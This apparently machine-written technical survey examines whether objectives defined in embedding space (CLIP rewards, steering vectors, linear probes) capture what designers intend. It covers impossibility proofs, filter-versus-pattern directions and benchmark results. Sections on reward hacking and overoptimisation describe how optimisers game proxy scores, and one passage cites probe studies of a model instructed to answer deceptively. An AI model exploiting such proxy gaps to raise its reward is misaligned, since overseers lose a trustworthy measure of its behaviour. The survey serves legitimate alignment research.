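# Objectives defined in embedding space and whether their directions mean what designers intend

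## What it means to define an objective in embedding space

To train a machine learning system, a designer normally needs a number that goes up when the system does well. For goals such as "kneel" or "be honest", it is hard to write a formula for that number by hand, and paying people to rate thousands of attempts is expensive. Neural networks offer another way, because they convert their inputs into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and inputs with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. A designer can therefore pick a point or a direction among the vectors as the goal. For example, a designer could reward a robot when the vector of its camera image comes close to the vector of the words "a humanoid robot kneeling", or push a chatbot's internal vectors in the direction that leads from dishonest answers to honest ones.

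The shortcut works only if the chosen point or direction represents what the designer meant. It must also keep that meaning after a search or training process has optimized heavily for the score, which is much harder.

### Embeddings and CLIP

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes to represent an input. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that accepts text, images, audio and video. The model cuts the input into pieces, computes a vector for each piece, averages these vectors and maps the average to 768 numbers. It then rescales the result to length 1. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger Google model that outputs 3,072 numbers. Training only arranges the vectors so that similar inputs lie near one another, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single number.

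"Near" usually means "at a small angle". The standard measure is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the denominator is 1, so the cosine equals x · y.

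Comparing a picture with a sentence takes a space that holds both. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built one at OpenAI with CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. They collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of N such pairs, embeds every image and every text, and computes the cosine for all N × N combinations. Training then adjusts both networks to raise the cosine of the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N false ones. At the batch size the team used, 32,768, a single step involves more than a billion false pairs. For image number i the quantity to minimise is

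−log [ exp(cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ) ]

where I and T are image and text embeddings and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply small differences in cosine count. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right caption. CLIP's training averages this with the same quantity computed from the captions' side. Researchers call such training contrastive, because it works by contrasting true pairs with false ones.

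One could then make an image classifier by typing the names of the categories. Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known older network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. If typed words can be used to pick out the right pictures, people might also be able to use them to specify a goal.

The contrastive loss falls when the true caption scores higher than the other captions in the batch. It doesn't fix what a cosine of 0.3 means, or make a full kneel score higher than a partial one. A designer who uses the cosine as a reward relies on its size, but contrastive training mostly determines the order of the scores. Both Google models still use contrastive training, and Schechter Vera and colleagues add penalties to it, some to calibrate the absolute scores and one to spread out the vectors,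 which tend to bunch into narrow cones.

### Activations inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation. Unlike CLIP's outputs, activations are intermediate results, and the model is not trained to make them comparable by angle.

An experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) illustrates what a model's activations can contain. Marks and Tegmark gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in a prompt that calls for TRUE or FALSE. At one token and one layer at a time, they replaced the activation with the one recorded when the sentence had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", then measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. The replacement had a large effect at only a few locations. One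 group of these was at the end of the statement and its full stop, where, they suggest, the model stores whether the whole statement is true.

### Four kinds of objective

The simplest objective is similarity to a text embedding. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot this way, using the kneeling prompt quoted above. If s is the embedding of what the camera shows and g the embedding of the task description, the reward is

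R = cos(s, g)

A reinforcement learning algorithm then tries out behaviour and strengthens whatever earns more reward. A reward of this form is called a CLIP reward.

The next kind uses a second text as a baseline, for instance "a humanoid robot" with no mention of kneeling. With b as its embedding, the vector g − b is a difference direction, and the score is the projection of s onto it, that is, how far s reaches along it:

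score = s · (g − b) / ‖g − b‖

The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two texts share and leave only what represents kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues use a related formula, a regularised CLIP reward that measures closeness to g after moving s partway towards the line through b and g. Image-editing methods use another, the directional CLIP loss, which favours edits that shift the image's embedding parallel to the difference between two text embeddings.

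Inside a language model the usual tool is a steering vector. The designer collects activations from texts that show the concept and from texts that do not, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, then replace each activation a with a + α v/‖v‖ while the model writes, where α sets the strength. They set α to a multiple of the average length of the activations without the concept, so that the size of the added vector is proportional to the typical size of those activations. The designer changes the model's activations directly, with no score to maximise.

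A linear probe goes back to scoring. It is a small classifier fitted to labelled activations, and Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write its score in the standard form, which with w for the direction and k for a constant is

q(a) = w · a + k

A high value of q means the concept is probably present. A training process can use q as a reward, or as a penalty if the concept is unwanted.

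### A worked example

Suppose an embedding space had three labelled axes: "robot in view", "kneeling" and "floor texture". Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabelled entries, and the numbers below are invented. The task text "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the embedding g = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the baseline "a humanoid robot" has b = (1, 0, 0). The system receives three camera images.

| Image | Embedding | Cosine with g | Projection onto g − b |
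|---|---|---|---|
| A: robot kneeling | (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| B: robot standing | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| C: robot crouching slightly, close to the camera | (0.95, 0.3, 0.09) | 0.94 | −0.02 |

Under plain cosine similarity, the slight crouch scores highest, and kneeling scores only 0.04 higher than standing. Most of the weight in g is on "robot in view", so filling the frame with the robot is an easy way to score well. Image A has the right amount of kneeling but also shows a lot of floor. Because all vectors have length 1, a larger floor component makes the other components smaller.

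The difference direction corrects the ranking. Scaled to length 1, it is about (−0.32, 0.95, 0), so nearly all the credit now goes to kneeling, and A clearly ranks first.

The first entry of that direction is negative, though, because the task text puts less weight on the robot than the baseline does, 0.8 against 1. The subtraction therefore creates a small, unintended penalty for showing a robot. A fourth image, with the embedding (0, 1, 0), shows something kneeling but no robot. Its cosine with g is 0.60, the lowest of the four, but its projection is 0.95, by far the highest. The difference direction looked like a good measure of a kneeling robot on the three original images, but a search over all possible images would pass over them in favor of images like the fourth.

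### Why a direction might stand for a concept

The idea that makes all this plausible is the linear representation hypothesis. Informally, it holds that networks represent concepts as directions, so that more of a concept means further along its direction. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one arrow for gender could be added to any word. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which a hidden state h is the sum of one vector for each concept present:

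h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If that is right, adding a vector adds a concept, and projecting onto a concept's direction measures that concept. Any other vector in the sum that is not perpendicular to that direction distorts the measurement.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as language models arranging the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is safe to assume but gives little assurance that any particular concept is a direction. One set of word embeddings solved 75% of analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen" on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The choice of concept also matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes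 for the concept a human would try first, "black stone or white stone", reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only after someone specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. That seems right, and it applies to objectives too. A direction that works for sentiment in one model is weak evidence that an honesty direction will work in another.

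### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a direction "means" kneeling or honesty could be claiming any of four things:

1. The direction tracks the concept on ordinary data, so that inputs with more of the concept score higher.
2. Adding the direction produces the concept in what the network does.
3. Adding the direction changes nothing else.
4. The inputs that maximise the score still show the concept.

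Different experiments test different claims. Scoring a fixed collection of images or sentences gives evidence about whether the score tracks the concept. Steering a model with the vector shows whether the vector produces the concept and, if someone checks, what else it changes. Only running an optimiser against the score shows what the inputs that maximise it look like. Interpretability audits, which break a direction into components, help explain a failure of any of the four claims. A proof can rule out some objectives before anyone runs them.

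The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that produces it, even when activations are perfectly linear in their features. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that truth moves an activation by (1, 0) and that another feature, such as how familiar a statement sounds, moves it by (1, 1). A statement with truth t and familiarity f then sits at (t + f, f). The direction (1, −1) reads off truth without error, since (t + f) − f = t. But adding (1, −1) to an activation is the same as adding two steps of truth and subtracting one step of familiarity, so steering with this direction also makes statements sound less familiar. A difference of means over statements balanced for familiarity would recover (1, 0), which is the right direction to add but a noisier one to read with. Fel and colleagues make the general point that a probe may learn a different direction from the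 one along which activations change, because the learned direction detects the concept more accurately. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes classified true and false statements about as well as other probes, and that their directions had more influence on the model's answers.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also affect the model's answers. The model was Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features. Removing features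 on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. When the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features. The effect is moderate and comes from one model and one task, but it shows that much of what a good detector uses can have little effect on the model's answers.

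The claim that steering changes nothing else assumes that concepts that do not logically interfere lie in perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes this as the ideal case, in which steering has no side effects. In practice it can have them, and Hiramatsu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a "happiness" vector could make a model comply with harmful requests and that steering along a feature for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. They take such cases as a sign that one steering vector often combines several concepts.

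### Optimisation pressure and reward hacking

An objective differs from a measurement because it involves a claim about the inputs that maximise it. Optimisation pressure is how hard a search or training process pushes a score upward. Reward hacking is raising the score without achieving what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, using a proxy reward (the one in use) and a true reward (the one the designer cares about). A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is so strict that, over the set of all stochastic policies (all ways of behaving that may involve chance), two reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant.

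A proxy that tracks the true reward can still be a poor objective to optimise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference behaviour, but the behaviour that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference did. The correlation holds in the situations that the reference behaviour produces, but optimisation leads to other situations, where it may not hold. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same process in terms of errors in the score. An error that almost never matters for the starting model can become common once selection or training favours it.

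*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking partly to compression. An evaluator reduces a complex situation to one number, so many different behaviours get the same score, and optimisation tends towards whichever of them is easiest to reach. With cosine similarity, for example, every image whose embedding lies at the same angle to g gets the same reward. In a space of 768 dimensions, an embedding's direction can vary in 766 independent ways without changing that angle.

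Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised a language model against the small ones. One method was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As a gauge of pressure they took d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n the large model's score followed

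R(d) = d (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small model and its training data. The true score rises, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back at its starting level by d = α/β.

The usual remedy is to cap the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how large the cap should be. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where K is the cap and M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Their experiments fit this closely. Raising the cap beyond log M adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. An off-the-shelf CLIP reward has no M, since nobody collected comparisons for the task, so this rule can't be used to choose its cap.

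A budget set for one optimiser also doesn't carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and they warn against using divergence to compare the two methods. A direction that survives picking the best of a thousand samples may still break under a long reinforcement learning run.

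## Mathematical results on what a similarity score can represent

Designers can use algebra to answer some questions about a similarity score before optimising against it. The most basic question is whether training determines the score at all.

### Cosines that training leaves open

A film service can give each user and each film a vector, and predict how much the user will like the film from the dot product of the two. Engineers then often measure how similar two films are by the cosine between their vectors, although training never used the cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this cosine can be arbitrary.

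Their model takes a table X of users and items and learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ approximates X. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal,

(XAD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = XA D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = XABᵀ

Multiplying one entry of every user vector by a nonzero constant and dividing the same entry of every item vector by that constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose two films have the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 3). The predictions are 5 and −1. Dividing the second entry of each film's vector by 10 and multiplying the user's by 10 changes the films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the user to (2, 30). The predictions are still 5 and −1, but the cosine between the films has risen from 0 to 0.98.

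Whether training removes this freedom depends on how it penalises large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, every choice of D does equally well. When the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one choice makes all the item vectors perpendicular to each other. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of meaning.

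The result doesn't carry over directly to CLIP, because CLIP's loss is computed from the cosines themselves, so stretching an entry changes both the cosines and the loss. Steck and colleagues list training on cosines among their remedies.

CLIP's training loss still leaves the size of similarity scores undetermined. Multiplying every embedding by a number a below 1 and appending the same extra entry, b = √(1 − a²), to each keeps every vector at length 1 and changes each image–text cosine c to a²c + b². The added constant cancels in the loss, and the learned scale τ can absorb the factor a². With a² = 0.5, cosines of 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.60 and 0.65 without changing the loss. The ranking of images stays the same, but the scores and the gaps between them change.

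A language model's vectors can be changed in even more ways than the recommender's without affecting its output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the model's last step, which gives word y after context x a probability proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the context's vector and γ(y) is the word's. Replacing every γ with Aγ + β and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A and constant vector β, leaves all the probabilities the same. It generally changes the angles between word vectors, so training gives no reason to expect the ordinary cosine between two concept directions in the word-vector space to mean anything.

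*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this into a general test. If rewriting a network's parameters changes a measured quantity but not what the network computes, that quantity belongs to the parameters and not to the model. Inside an attention layer, the "query" and "key" vectors that decide which earlier tokens to draw on can go through any matching pair of invertible maps without changing the layer's output, so their cosines fail the test. The same rewriting leaves the model's main activations unchanged, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there.

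### A proof that CLIP cannot do everything at once

Cosine similarity may be unable to express what a caption means, even when it is well defined. Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, gave an early impossibility proof under the very strict requirement that an image have a cosine of exactly 1 with true descriptions and −1 with false ones. A picture of a cat and a picture of a dog both fit the caption "a cat or a dog", so both must point in exactly the same direction as that caption, and therefore as each other. The same reasoning puts every image and caption on one line, where a caption that is true of one image and false of another would have to point in two opposite directions. Brody left open what happens if a cosine of nearly 1 is enough.

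Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, use comparisons instead of exact values. They assume perfect encoders that can put each image and text anywhere on the unit sphere, and ask whether any placement meets four conditions. Below, i and t are image and text embeddings, x, y and z are objects, a and b are attributes such as colours, and ¬x means "not x".

| Condition | What it requires |
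|---|---|
| 1. Basic content | i(x)·t(x) > i(x)·t(y); an image of x and y is closer to "x" than to an absent z; two images of x with different attributes are closer to each other than to an image of y |
| 2. Attribute binding | i(xₐ)·t(a) > i(x_b)·t(a); images with swapped attributes differ, so i(xₐ, y_b)·i(x_b, yₐ) < 1 |
| 3. Spatial relations | Images that differ only in where things are have a cosine below 1; sharing a location or relation brings images closer |
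| 4. Negation | t(x)·t(¬x) < t(y)·t(¬x); i(x)·t(¬x) < i(x)·t(y); t(x)·t(y) < t(¬x)·t(¬y) |

The proof begins with an image of two objects. Kang and colleagues place it where it is as close as possible to each object's own image and as far as possible from the images of all M − 2 other objects. That is, i(x₁, x₂) should maximise its dot product with

i(x₁) + i(x₂) − Σⱼ₌₃ᴹ i(xⱼ) = 2i(x₁) + 2i(x₂) − Σⱼ₌₁ᴹ i(xⱼ)

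If the M object vectors are spread evenly around the sphere, the last sum is about zero. The best position then points along i(x₁) + i(x₂), so a two-object embedding is the sum of two single-object embeddings, rescaled to length 1.

If an image's embedding is the rescaled sum of k perpendicular unit vectors, one for each object, its cosine with each vector is 1/√k, so adding an object lowers the cosine for the others. In photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, Kang and colleagues found that the cosine between an image and the label of an object in it does fall as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, it is no higher than for images of random noise.

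Attributes come next. Images of a red car and a black car must stay close together, so an attribute can shift an object's embedding only a little, and the shift has to lean towards the attribute's word. Kang and colleagues therefore write

i(xₐ) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a)

with δ small and p chosen to keep the length at 1. For two objects that are equally related to the attribute, p is the same. Leaving out the weights, the two scenes are

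red cube, blue ball = (cube + red) + (ball + blue)

blue cube, red ball = (cube + blue) + (ball + red)

These are the same four vectors in a different order, so their sum is the same. The two images therefore have the same embedding, which violates the binding condition. No score computed from the embeddings, cosine or otherwise, could tell them apart.

The best position for "not x" is exactly opposite x, by the same kind of argument. Reversing two vectors preserves the angle between them, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are as far apart as "chair" and "penguin". The condition requires the two negations to be closer than that, since many pictures contain neither a chair nor a penguin.

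The abstract of *Is CLIP ideal?* claims that no CLIP-like space can satisfy any two of the four conditions together. The body argues only that a space meeting the basic-content condition cannot meet any of the others, which leaves open, for example, a space that handles binding and negation but not basic content. This gap matters little in practice, because a score that doesn't reflect basic content, such as whether an image shows a cat, would be of little use.

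### Where the proof gives way

A larger problem is that the conditions are inequalities, which many placements can satisfy, while the proof examines one placement. The binding argument also assumes that "red" shifts every object by the same vector. Drop that assumption and the collision disappears. Take five perpendicular axes for cube, ball, red, blue and one spare, and these invented embeddings:

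| Image | Cube | Ball | Red | Blue | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Blue cube | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Red ball | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.33 |

The two scenes are still sums of their objects, as the proof requires. They agree on the first four axes and have opposite signs on the fifth, so their cosine is 0.60. With the plain words and plain objects on their own axes, these vectors meet both the basic-content and binding conditions.

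Kang and colleagues modeled deviations from the shared shift as random noise and found that the cosine between the swapped scenes stayed at about 1. But their condition requires only that the cosine be less than 1, and a trained network could learn a systematic difference that random noise would not produce.

Negation has a similar way out. Let n be a "not" vector perpendicular to all the object words, and set

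t(¬x) = (n − t(x)) / √2

When the object words are perpendicular to one another, "not chair" has a cosine of −0.71 with "chair", 0 with "penguin" and 0.5 with "not penguin". All three negation inequalities hold.

The spatial proof compares three pictures. Picture 1 shares a location with picture 2 and a relation with picture 3. For each picture, the proof subtracts at full strength every caption that doesn't fit. This makes the spatial parts of pictures 2 and 3 exact opposites, so picture 1 can't be close to both. If the captions that don't fit contribute nothing instead, picture 1 is close to both.

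The proof describes what goes wrong when an encoder represents scenes by adding up shared parts, so it doesn't rule out every space that uses cosines. Experiments are needed to determine whether CLIP represents scenes this way.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP's embeddings preserve binding, the link between each object and its attributes. If swapping the colours of two objects left the embedding unchanged, no classifier could recover which object has which colour. The researchers trained linear probes on CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes to name the attribute of a given object, and tested them on combinations the probes had not seen. Across three synthetic datasets, the probes were right 95 to 99% of the time on images and 99 to 100% on texts. Probes on control encoders, which were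 trained to register attributes without linking them to objects, reached 66% on images and 85% on texts, so the text result is less striking.

Yet when CLIP chose between the correct caption and the swapped one by cosine, it did little better than chance. The embeddings contain the binding, but it barely affects the cosine between an image and a text. A probe's weights for the same attribute pointed in quite different directions for images and texts, with cosines between 0.09 and 0.20. When Koishigarina and colleagues applied a single learned matrix to the text embeddings before taking the dot product, CLIP chose the correct caption 94 to 97% of the time.

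Re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can help with binding, contrary to what Kang and colleagues argued. Their claim has better support on spatial relations, where a small network they trained to score pairs of CLIP embeddings performed close to chance. Their own remedy gives a small network the cosines between every word and every image patch, instead of using a single embedding.

For a designer, CLIP's behaviour is nearly as bad as a true collision. An optimiser that uses the plain cosine to "a red cube and a blue ball" gets almost no signal about which object should be red, even if a better score could extract that information from the same embeddings.

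### A negation direction inside CLIP

CLIP's final scores for negated text look much as if the word "not" were missing. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that CLIP gets a negated attribute right on exactly the examples where it gets the plain attribute wrong.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the missing information earlier in the text encoder. They had a language model negate 4,000 image captions, recorded the encoder's activations at the final token, and trained a linear classifier to separate the originals from the negated versions. At the fourth layer it was at least 99% accurate in all three CLIP models they tried. They then used the classifier's weights w as a steering vector, replacing each activation h with

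(1 − α) h + α ‖h‖ w/‖w‖

at every layer, with α = 0.13. On 900 short queries such as a supermarket scene with no cashier, the share of top-ranked images that a judge model accepted rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples reached 53.1%. With two smaller judge models the fine-tuned version came out slightly ahead, so the two methods are about level. A further test on unusual scenes raised the success rate from 0.6 to 0.8, but it had ten queries, so the gain is two queries.

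This only partly answers the impossibility proof. The proof concerns the final embeddings, but the 99% figure comes from a hidden layer. The steering result does apply to the final embeddings, since it showed that better text embeddings exist even when the image embeddings stay fixed. But nearly half of the top results were still wrong, so the steered embeddings are far from satisfying the inequalities for every pair of concepts.

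The vector also doesn't depend on what the query negates. It could serve as n, the shared "not" in the construction above, but the embedding of "no cashier" also has to move away from that of "cashier" in particular.

Even a correctly placed "not x" makes an odd objective. *SpaceVLM* (2025) treats a concept as a region of the sphere containing all embeddings whose cosine with the concept's text exceeds some threshold. Everything outside that region is "not x", and nearly any picture qualifies. If x is "cashier" and a designer instead maximises similarity to −t(x), the optimiser will keep going past pictures without a cashier towards the point opposite "cashier", and nothing guarantees that a sensible picture lies there.

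### Detecting a concept and changing it

Sammani and colleagues steered with a classifier's weights. But the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction along which the concept varies, as in the earlier example of truth and familiarity.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described the problem for brain recordings. They call the detecting direction a filter and the varying direction a pattern. In one of their examples, two sensors record a person who is imagining a movement of either the left or the right hand. The average reading is (1.5, 0) for one hand and (−1.5, 0) for the other, so the pattern is (1, 0) and the second sensor contains no information about the hand. The noise has the covariance matrix

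Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

so when the noise in one sensor goes up, the noise in the other tends to go down. The best linear classifier exploits this. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference of the averages, which works out to (1, 2). Adding twice the second sensor leaves the gap between the two hands at 3 and cuts the variance of the noise from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation with the true label rises from 0.83 to 0.92.

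The filter (1, 2) and the pattern (1, 0) are 63° apart. The filter is the better detector, but it puts most of its weight on a sensor unrelated to the concept, so steering along it would mainly change that sensor.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to get back from a filter w to its pattern, by multiplying it by the covariance of the data:

pattern = Σₓ w / variance of (w · x)

*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* describes using this formula to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder. When a concept is either present or absent, the pattern has the same direction as the difference of averages that steering usually starts from.

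The same split appears in image networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added artificial concepts to image datasets, such as a timestamp on some skin-cancer photographs. They could make each picture with and without the concept, so they knew the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, while the classifier weights separated the pictures better.

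Park and colleagues reach a related conclusion for language models. In their setting, the difference between two word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", measures a concept in a context, because its dot product with the context vector is proportional to the log odds of the female word over the male one. A vector that changes only that concept must instead be perpendicular to the vectors that measure all independent concepts, so that adding it doesn't change their measurements.

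Suppose that an embedding's dot product with (1, 0) measures gender and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) measures French versus English. Steering along (1, 0) also raises the language score by 0.6 for every unit it raises the gender score. The steering vector that changes only the gender score is (0.8, −0.6), which raises it by 0.8. This vector is about 37° away from (1, 0).

To convert one kind of vector into the other, Park and colleagues propose a new inner product, which they call causal:

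⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. It rests on the assumption that independent concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words. If that holds, independent concepts are perpendicular under this product, and multiplying a reading vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns it into the steering vector for the same concept. The same inverse covariance turned a pattern into a filter in the brain example.

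Park and colleagues' theory allows more than one causal product, and they say they have no principle for choosing among them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicularity reported in this line of work appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. This objection is fair. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, so finding that two concepts are perpendicular is weak evidence for the theory.

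However, some choice of inner product is unavoidable. Yao and colleagues point out that a change of coordinates A turns a displacement v into Av and a probe w into A⁻ᵀw. They prove that no conversion between displacements and probes is consistent under every such change unless one adds an inner product. Someone who steers with raw probe weights has chosen the ordinary dot product, probably without meaning to. Steering vectors are also ambiguous because different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output.

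### What a wrong angle costs

Suppose, then, that a designer has the wrong direction. Let c be the true concept direction and d the one in use, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Assume that the amount of the concept in an input with embedding s is exactly c · s, and that an optimiser can reach every s of length 1. The score d · s is highest at s = d. The amount of the concept there is

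c · d = cos θ

and the most anyone could have had is 1, at s = c.

| Angle between d and c | Concept obtained (cos θ) | Movement in other directions (sin θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 63° | 0.45 | 0.89 |

A direction that is 30° off still achieves 87% of the optimum, and extra optimisation pressure can't make the final result worse, because the search ends at d. The side effects are larger than the 13% loss, since half a unit of movement goes into directions the designer didn't intend. This matters a great deal if one of them is, say, willingness to help with harmful requests.

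Under these assumptions, a system that starts with little of the concept can't gain it and then lose it all, which is the pattern in the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward models. A tilted direction alone doesn't explain large failures, so at least one assumption must be false when they occur.

The embedding may not determine how much of the concept an input contains. If a right input and a wrong input have the same embedding, as in the cube-and-ball collision, every direction gives them the same score.

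The concept may also be nonlinear. A robot can lean too far forward to count as kneeling, and a reply can be so polite that it stops being useful. If the concept is a region, as in *SpaceVLM*, a higher score inside the region need not mean more of the concept, and the highest-scoring point may lie outside the region.

Finally, the optimiser may be unable to reach every vector. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate parts of the sphere (the "modality gap"), so ordinary images don't come close to the text vector they are supposed to match. Limits on which vectors are reachable can greatly change the result. Suppose that c points at 0° on a circle, d points at 30°, and only two inputs are available, at −40° and 85°. The input at −40° has 0.77 of the concept but a score of cos 70° = 0.34. The input at 85° has a higher score, cos 55° = 0.57, so the optimiser picks it, even though it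 has only 0.09 of the concept, almost 90% less than the other input.

For an arbitrary set of reachable inputs, the most one can guarantee comes from the distance between the two directions, ‖d − c‖ = 2 sin(θ/2). Switching from c to d can change any input's score by at most this much. The input that wins under d can therefore fall short of the best reachable one by up to twice that distance:

shortfall ≤ 4 sin(θ/2)

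At 30°, the bound on the shortfall is 1.04, which gives no protection when the best reachable input has only 0.3 of the concept. The direction would have to be within about 3° of the true one to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1.

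## Tests on fixed data: what similarity scores reward before anything is optimised

Algebra can show what a similarity score could represent, but finding out what a trained encoder has learned requires testing it. The simplest test is to score existing images and texts. An experimenter picks inputs that people can easily rank and checks whether cosine similarity ranks them the same way, without any search or training to raise the score.

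### Word order and attributes

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark built from photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations. One test pairs a photograph with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Another swaps attributes, so that the crouched cat and the open door become an open cat and a crouched door. Guessing scores 50% on both tests. CLIP scored 62% on attributes, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

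The team also shuffled the words of every caption in two standard image-search datasets. Most models still found the right picture almost as often. The words "horse", "eating" and "grass", in any order, are enough to find the one photograph of a grazing horse among thousands of other scenes. Contrastive training involves the same kind of search, so an encoder can do well at it without learning word order.

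Wrong captions in ARO can be implausible, such as one in which grass eats a horse, so a model can reject them without seeing the image. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that text-only models of plausibility and grammar beat 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks from benchmarks of this type. For their own benchmark, they had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions, then dropped examples until the text-only models fell to 50%, the chance level. On the remaining 7,512 examples, CLIP models scored up to 97% when the wrong caption replaced an object. They scored 51 to 67% when it swapped two objects and 50 to 75% when it swapped two attributes. People scored at least 99% on both kinds of swap.

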